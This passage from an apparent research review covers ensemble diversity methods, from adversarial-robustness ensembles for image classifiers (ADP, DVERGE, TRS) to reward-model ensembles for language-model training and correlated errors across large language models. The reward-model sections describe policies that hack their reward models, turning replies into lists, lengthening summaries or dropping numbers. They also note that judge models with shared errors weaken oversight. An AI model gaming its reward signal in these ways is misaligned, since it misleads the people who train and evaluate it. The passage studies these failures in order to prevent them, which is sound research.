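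*DVERGE* also re-tests ADP with newly trained networks. Between 60% and 70% of the alterations that fooled one ADP member also fooled another. This suggests that the idea itself has a weakness, in addition to the flaws in the tests. The determinant makes members rank the wrong classes differently on the original image, but it does not control how their predictions change when the image is altered, so two members can have different second choices and still lose confidence in the correct class for the same reason.

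### Different gradients

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, target those changes directly. The gradient of a member's loss with respect to the image gives the direction of change that raises the loss fastest. If two members' gradients point the same way, the same small change harms both. Their method adds a penalty to the average classification loss:

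λ × log[sum over all pairs of members of exp(cosine similarity of their gradients)]

Teney and colleagues also penalise similar gradients, but they do so to find a second explanation of the data. The penalty used here against adversarial inputs is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which gives extra weight to the most similar pair of members. With three members and pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0 and 0, the penalty is 1.50. If every pair has a similarity of 0.3, the average is the same but the penalty is 1.40.

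Kariyappa and Qureshi claimed robustness only to transfer attacks. With five ResNet-20 networks at ε = 0.03, accuracy in the most damaging of five tests rose from 8.6% to 50.0% with the gradient penalty, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 88.9% to 84.0%. Part of the gain might come from noise, since they mention noisy training images only for the diverse ensembles. In the same experiment, an ensemble trained without the penalty on altered images from a separate, fixed network reached 65.9% and lost only one point on unaltered images. Adding the penalty raised the 65.9% to 71.3% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by another 3.2 points.

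### Different vulnerable features

Yang and colleagues argue that gradients are an imperfect measure of the weaknesses two networks share, so their method, DVERGE, works directly with the vulnerable features. For each member of the ensemble, it generates images that look like one thing, such as a ship, but that one of the member's hidden layers represents as another, such as a dog. It then trains the other members to label those images as ships. Each member thus learns not to rely on the patterns that mislead the others, but it may keep weaknesses of its own, whereas adversarial training trains every network against its own weaknesses.

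The table gives Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results as the percentage of images classified correctly, averaged over three runs. In the transfer test, an image counts as correct only if the ensemble classifies all 30 altered versions of it correctly.

| Training method | Members | Unaltered | Transfer, ε = 0.03 | White-box, ε = 0.01 | White-box, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 93.9 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
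| ADP | 3 | 92.8 | 0 | 9.3 | 0 |
| Gradient penalty | 3 | 88.3 | 39.8 | 9.3 | 0 |
| DVERGE | 3 | 91.3 | 51.0 | 37.4 | 2.2 |
| DVERGE | 8 | 91.1 | 65.0 | 56.5 | 10.7 |
| Adversarial training | 3 | 77.2 | 73.2 | 69.1 | 48.2 |
| Adversarial training | 8 | 79.4 | 74.9 | 70.9 | 48.9 |
| DVERGE and adversarial training | 8 | 85.0 | 76.8 | 72.3 | 40.8 |

DVERGE gave the ensemble's members different weaknesses. In a three-member ensemble, only 3% to 6% of the alterations that fooled one member also fooled another. With the gradient penalty, more than 80% still transferred between two of the three members.

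Preventing attacks from transferring between members was harder in larger ensembles. When Yang and colleagues trained five members at the strength that had worked best for three, 79% of the alterations that fooled the second member also fooled the fourth. Ensemble accuracy under transfer attacks also depends on what the attacker knows. When the attacker's substitute networks had also been trained with DVERGE, accuracy at ε = 0.03 fell from 51.0% to 23.8% for the three-member ensemble and from 65.0% to 32.0% for the eight-member ensemble.

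### Why low transfer does not protect the average

In an ensemble of three DVERGE members, almost no image alterations made to fool one member transferred to the others at ε = 0.03, yet the ensemble's accuracy under white-box attack was 2.2%. These results are compatible because a white-box attacker looks for a single alteration that fools the members' average prediction.

Suppose one ensemble member gives a wrong answer if pixel 1 changes by 0.03, and another does if pixel 2 changes by 0.03. Neither change fools the other member, but making both changes fools both members. If an attacker may change every pixel by up to 0.03, the pair therefore gets no protection from having entirely different weaknesses. If the limit applied to the Euclidean length of the whole change instead, fooling both members would take a change √2 times as large, and fooling M such members would take one √M times as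 large.

The averaged prediction can also be wrong when most members are right. If an alteration lowers one member's probability for the correct class to 0.01 and leaves the other two at 0.6, the average is 0.40. In a two-class problem the ensemble is then wrong, even though the alteration did not transfer to the other two members.

### Gradients and smoothness

*TRS* (2021) gives a mathematical reason why dissimilar gradients are not enough even to prevent transfer. A gradient describes the loss only very close to an image. If it changes quickly from point to point, two members can have gradients at right angles almost everywhere and still have decision boundaries that lie very close together. For an attack that aims at a particular wrong class, the paper proves that the probability of transfer between two models is at most

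(sum of the models' average losses) / [ℓ − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − cε²]

as long as the denominator is positive. Here ℓ is the smallest loss that either model assigns to the attacker's chosen class, B is the maximum length of the gradients, S is their largest cosine similarity, and c limits how quickly they change. In this bound ε measures the overall length of the alteration.

Similarity has a fairly small effect on the bound. Changing the gradients from identical directions (S = 1) to right angles (S = 0) lowers the factor after εB from 2 to 1.71. If ℓ = 5, εB = 1 and cε² = 0.5, that reduces the bound by about a tenth, while halving the gradients' length reduces it by more than a quarter.

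The TRS method therefore penalises both the similarity of the members' gradients and the largest gradients it can find near each training image. It uses the absolute value of the similarity because the similarity penalty would otherwise be lowest when two members had opposite gradients, and any change that helped one would then harm the other. The table gives white-box accuracy on CIFAR-10 in one of the paper's stronger tests.

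| Method | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 9.0 | 0.1 |
| Kariyappa and Qureshi's gradient penalty | 8.3 | 0.6 |
| DVERGE | 37.1 | 10.5 |
| TRS, similarity penalty only | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TRS, similarity plus gradient length at the image itself | 15.7 | 0.5 |
| TRS, full method | 50.5 | 15.1 |

The scores for the three older methods are close to those of Yang and colleagues, which makes both sets of measurements more credible. A weak test can overstate robustness. With the similarity penalty alone, the ensemble scored 56.1% at ε = 0.02 in the simplest test and 0.0% in three stronger ones.

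*TRS* reports that both parts of its loss contribute, but the table mainly shows how much smoothness adds. Smoothness also protects each member separately, because a small change to the input cannot raise a member's loss much if the loss has small gradients. So not all of the improvement is due to diversity. The full method's scores come from its developers, as ADP's first results did.

### Compared with adversarial training

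In the white-box test at ε = 0.03, Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained ensembles kept 48% to 49% accuracy, while an eight-member DVERGE ensemble kept 10.7%. DVERGE was more accurate on unaltered images, by almost 12 percentage points with eight members, and on images with very small transferred alterations. In the transfer test at ε = 0.01, it scored 85.2%, compared with 78.2% for adversarial training. DVERGE was only slightly faster to train, taking 10.5 hours for three members compared with 11.5 hours for adversarial training.

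An eight-member ensemble combining the two methods was more accurate than adversarial training alone, both on unaltered images and in the transfer test, but its white-box accuracy at ε = 0.03 was lower, at 40.8% compared with 48.9%. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to limited capacity, because a network that uses more of its capacity for varied but fragile patterns has less left for robust ones.

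Later surveys are consistent with this ranking. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) counts adversarial training among the few defences that kept any advantage under the kind of testing Tramèr and colleagues advocate. *LOTOS* (2024), which presents a newer way to train robust ensembles, and *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describe recent methods that add adversarial training to the earlier diversity defences. Some of the methods in the 2025 review save time by training on faster but weaker attacks while making the members' internal representations differ. Tramèr and colleagues had warned that a network that learns to resist weak attacks in training may still fail against stronger ones. Several of the combined defences they examined were less robust than adversarial training alone.

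## Ensembles of fine-tuned language models

Most of the ensembles discussed so far consisted of networks trained from scratch, each from its own random weights. Few people can afford to train language models this way. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a network learns to predict text, costs far more than fine-tuning, the short stage that adapts it to a task. Ensemble members therefore usually start from the same pretrained network, and a new seed changes little more than the order of the fine-tuning data and the initial weights of a small output layer. Errors the network learned in pretraining carry over to every member.

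A simple model with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose a member's error is the sum of three independent parts: one from the fine-tuning data (variance 0.3), one from the pretraining run (0.5) and one from the fine-tuning seed (0.2). All members use the same fine-tuning data.

| What differs between members | Variance between members | Error variance, average of five | Error variance, average of very many |
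|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning seed | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.8 |
| Pretraining run and fine-tuning seed | 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.3 |

When the members of an ensemble are fine-tuned from the same pretrained network, averaging their predictions removes little of the error, and their disagreement reflects only a fifth of the error. Pretraining each member separately improves both the averaging and the disagreement estimate, but changing the random seeds can't remove the error that comes from fine-tuning every member on the same data.

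### Reward-model ensembles

Much of the evidence concerns reward models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. A language model, called the policy, is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A simpler method, best-of-n, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

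Both methods search for high scores, so they also find answers that the reward model overrates. Past some point, further optimisation raises the score while the answers get worse, a failure known as overoptimisation or reward hacking.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested whether ensembles prevent this. A "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human raters, labelling the training pairs and scoring the final answers. The ensemble consisted of five reward models, each with 44 million parameters in the main experiments. They started from the same pretrained network and trained on the same data, differing only in random seed. In some experiments, 25% of the labels were deliberately wrong, to imitate disagreement between human raters.

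The table illustrates three ways of combining the scores, using made-up values.

| Answer | Members' scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member overrates it | 4, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.48 |
| Fairly good, all agree | 0.5 from each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All members overrate it | 2 from each | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The first answer ranks above the second under the mean but below it under the two cautious rules. The last answer ranks highest under all three, because its scores show no sign of the error.

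With best-of-n and up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles raised the gold score over that of a single reward model by up to about 30% when labels were clean and up to about 75% when they were noisy (the paper's abstract gives 70%). The cautious rules showed no overoptimisation, but taking the mean did when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the original model prevented it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large to prevent it, which made the final policy worse.

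Coste and colleagues also found that, with noisy labels, the variance between ensemble members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimised their mean, but only about 20% when the objective penalised that variance. Different seeds alone therefore produced some disagreement that the policy would have exploited without the penalty.

### Different pretraining runs

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained T5, an older text model, five times at each of three sizes, and fine-tuned every copy with five seeds. This gave 25 reward models per task and size, which they grouped into ensembles of five that differed either in pretraining seed or only in fine-tuning seed. (A new pretraining seed also meant a different sample of text.)

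The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary held-out comparisons but differed much more when choosing among many answers. In the table, agreement is how often two reward models pick the same answer out of 64 summaries or 32 assistant replies. The win rate is how often a larger reward model prefers the chosen answer to one from the original policy. Both ensembles use the mean score.

| Task and size of reward model | Agreement, same pretraining (%) | Agreement, different pretraining (%) | Win rate, single model (%) | Win rate, fine-tuning seeds (%) | Win rate, pretraining seeds (%) |
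|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 58.9 | 30.3 | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
| Summaries, 770 million | 54.6 | 26.0 | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 43.3 | 26.2 | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Assistant, 220 million | 54.8 | 31.8 | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Assistant, 770 million | 50.6 | 32.4 | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| Assistant, 3 billion | 46.6 | 34.5 | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

In every row, models from different pretraining runs disagreed more and made better ensembles than models that differed only in fine-tuning seed. The gap in agreement narrowed as the models grew, because changing the fine-tuning seed caused more disagreement in larger models. This is the opposite of the collapse seen in wide image classifiers, at least over this range of sizes.

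The extra gain from separate pretraining was also uneven. A second judge, a prompted language model that had not seen the preference data, compared the answers chosen by the largest reward models, and the gain was significant for summaries but not for assistant replies. In reinforcement learning on summaries with the weakest penalty, the larger reward model scored the final policies at 1.43 when they were trained with a single 770-million-parameter reward model, 1.56 with an ensemble that differed in fine-tuning seeds and 2.04 with one that differed in pretraining seeds. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the scores were 1.73, 2.36 and 2.37, so separate pretraining added almost nothing.

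Even separate pretraining left some errors in place. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five habits that policies developed when trained against these ensembles:

- About half of the assistant's replies became lists, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies in the human data.
- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length.
- The same summaries copied passages about twice as long from the source.
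- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter.
- They also left out numbers.

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to all members rewarding these habits. That explanation fits the lists less well, since only three of the five members, used alone, pushed the share of lists to about half. The experiment used the mean score, so a stricter rule for combining scores might have limited the lists.

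The preference data probably caused some of the shared errors. In the training data, people preferred slightly longer summaries, and every reward model learned from those choices, whatever its pretraining seed. Eisenstein and colleagues add that ensembles tend to be too certain far from their training data, and optimisation moves the policy there.

The two studies are compatible. Coste and colleagues used labels from another neural network, and these may have lacked the simple biases that a policy can exploit in human choices. Both studies are also old, and their reward models had at most 3 billion parameters.

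Later work looked for ensembles that need less compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) attached three linear output layers to one shared network and reached about the same gold reward as three separate reward models, with one pass through the training data instead of three. This comparison did not cover how much the output layers disagreed. *UMM-RM* (2025), in its review of related work, cites a comparison in which ensembles of adapters resisted reward hacking better than linear output layers did. It also describes averaging the weights of several reward models into one, which takes little compute to run but leaves no disagreement to measure.

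### Penalties on adapters

LoRA, the most common kind of adapter, adds the product BA of two thin trainable matrices to a frozen weight matrix. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so the product is zero and every adapted network initially computes the same features as the pretrained model. The ensemble members therefore have to become different during a short period of training on the same data.

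Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that ordinary adapter ensembles estimated uncertainty poorly, and blamed a lack of diversity. Their method stacks the members' A matrices on top of one another in each layer and rewards a high value of

nuclear norm of the stack / Frobenius norm of the stack

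The nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure its extent in each independent direction. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and dividing the nuclear norm by it removes the incentive to enlarge the weights. Suppose two members each contribute one row of length 1 to the matrix. If the rows are identical, the singular values are √2 and 0, and the ratio is 1. If the rows are at right angles, both singular values are 1 and the ratio is 2/√2, or about 1.41.

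Random rows in a large model are almost at right angles. Two rows with 4,000 inputs each have a typical cosine similarity of about 0.016. The ratio therefore starts close to its maximum, and the penalty can do little more than stop training from making the members more similar.

The rest of the loss leaves room for learner collusion because, as Zhai and colleagues write it, it depends only on the members' average reward, which corresponds to a diversity weight of 1. Any shifts in members' rewards that cancel in the average would be counted as uncertainty in the standard deviation between members. Adding the same amount to a reward model's scores for both answers in a pair also leaves the comparison unchanged, so Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term that keeps scores centred on zero.

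The table shows how well Zhai and colleagues' reward models predicted preferences. The smaller model has about 330 million parameters and the larger has 7 billion. Each ensemble has five members.

| Reward model | Accuracy, smaller (%) | Calibration error, smaller | Accuracy, larger (%) | Calibration error, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fully fine-tuned model | 69.4 | 0.485 | 68.5 | 0.515 |
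| Adapter ensemble | 69.7 | 0.480 | 71.0 | 0.496 |
| Adapter ensemble with penalty | 69.7 | 0.481 | 72.0 | 0.485 |

The penalty did not change the smaller model's accuracy. It raised the larger model's by one point, less than the 2.5 points gained by using an adapter ensemble at all. The calibration errors are hard to interpret, because by the usual definition a model that was right 69% of the time and always reported 50% confidence would have an error of only 0.19.

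Zhai and colleagues did measure disagreement between adapters as a policy moved away from its starting point. With ordinary adapters, disagreement rose quickly and then stopped distinguishing good answers from overoptimised ones. With the penalty, it rose gradually throughout. But each ensemble trained its own policy, so disagreement was measured on different answers in the two cases.

The full method also produced better policies than standard training, but standard training used a single reward model and did not penalise uncertainty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the diversity penalty. A policy that optimised only the diverse ensemble's mean reward still overoptimised.

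Şuteu and Şerban's 2026 method, described earlier, also controls small additions to a shared network. There is better evidence that the quantity it controls tracks disagreement, but that evidence comes from tests on images.

### Choosing what to label

Disagreement among ensemble members can also show which new labels would be most useful. But in earlier work from 2022, Gleave and Irving reported that ensembles did not give useful uncertainty estimates for language reward models. They suspected this was because the members shared the same pretrained network.

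Osband, Asghari and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks*, got better results with BERT, an early language model of just over 100 million parameters. They attached a small epistemic network containing a frozen random prior function. At each training step, they took 40 candidate examples and trained on the four whose predictions varied most with the random index. Across eight classification tasks, this needed only about half the labels to match the accuracy of ordinary training on all the data.

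The benefit came from using disagreement to choose the examples. The same network trained on randomly chosen examples did much worse, and on many tasks it did worse than ordinary training. Choosing examples by the entropy of a single prediction also made performance level off early on the main task, probably because it favoured ambiguous examples rather than informative ones.

The evidence for the prior function itself is weaker. Ensembles and dropout, which had no prior function, also saved many labels, though they required more computation. The small network differed from them in design as well as in its prior function, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

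In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) used ten small reward networks to choose which answers to have rated. The networks took the final features of a frozen language model, Gemini Nano, as input. To keep the networks different, training pulled each one's weights toward its own initial values. This variant had worked much less well than an added prior function in the chain experiments.

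For each prompt, the best method drew two of the ten networks at random and took the answer that each scored highest out of 100. If both networks scored the same answer highest, the method drew again. A simulated rater, built on the larger Gemini Pro, then compared the two answers. The method needed about 3,000 comparisons to reach the quality that random pairs of answers reached after 30,000.

Another method chose the pair of answers whose ranking the networks disagreed about most. It did very well at first but later fell far behind, apparently because it used comparisons on answers already known to be poor. Choosing pairs with more disagreement was therefore not always better.

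Dwaracherla and colleagues also checked the quality of the disagreement. The ten networks predicted single preferences about as well as one network did, but predicted pairs of preferences jointly much better. This shows that the disagreement was useful. The comparison did not include ten networks trained without the pull toward their initial weights, so it does not show that the disagreement had to be forced.

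### Separately built models

One can combine models from different developers instead of forcing members apart. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* did this with four commercial or open models and a fifth, gpt-oss-120b, fine-tuned on forecasting. It scored all 101 permitted ways of dividing five forecasts among the five models, using 113 yes-or-no questions. The best combination used two forecasts from the fine-tuned model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

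On a scale where constant 50% forecasts earn 0 points and perfect ones earn 100, excluding Grok 4 lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points and excluding the fine-tuned model lowered it by about 0.6. Excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because the two made such similar forecasts that one could largely replace the other. Using models from different developers therefore did not guarantee different errors, though fine-tuning on a specialised task seems to have helped produce them. The gains may be overstated, since the study selected and scored the best team on the same questions, and it gives no confidence intervals.

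Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured shared errors on a much larger scale. They calculated how often two models give the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. For 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. For 349 models on another leaderboard, with more choices per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

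More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. According to the regression for the first leaderboard, two models of average accuracy from different companies agreed on about 60% of the questions they both got wrong. If both were one standard deviation more accurate, the figure rose to about 74%, while coming from the same company added only 2 percentage points. On the other leaderboard, accuracy mattered less, and a shared company or architecture added 7 or 8 points.

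Part of the effect may come from the questions. Accurate models fail mainly on hard questions, where one wrong answer may be especially plausible, and an error in the answer key would make models that agree on the right answer look jointly wrong. But Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that adjusts for accuracy and takes the models' probabilities into account, and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

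Shared errors also distort evaluation. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overstates the accuracy of weaker models, because it accepts wrong answers it would also have given. The reward-model experiments have a similar weakness when they use another model in place of people. In the study by Eisenstein and colleagues, the judge that had not seen the preference data detected more reward hacking than the one trained on it.

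Separately built models therefore supply some of the diversity that penalties are meant to create, without making any member worse. They also differ because of their pretraining, in ways that a penalty on adapters cannot produce. But the strongest models, which are the most useful members, also tend to share the most errors. In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model to select the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants were rejected by every firm, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen independently at random. Some of that agreement is justified, since some applicants are unsuitable for the job, but the 20 selections were still far from independent.
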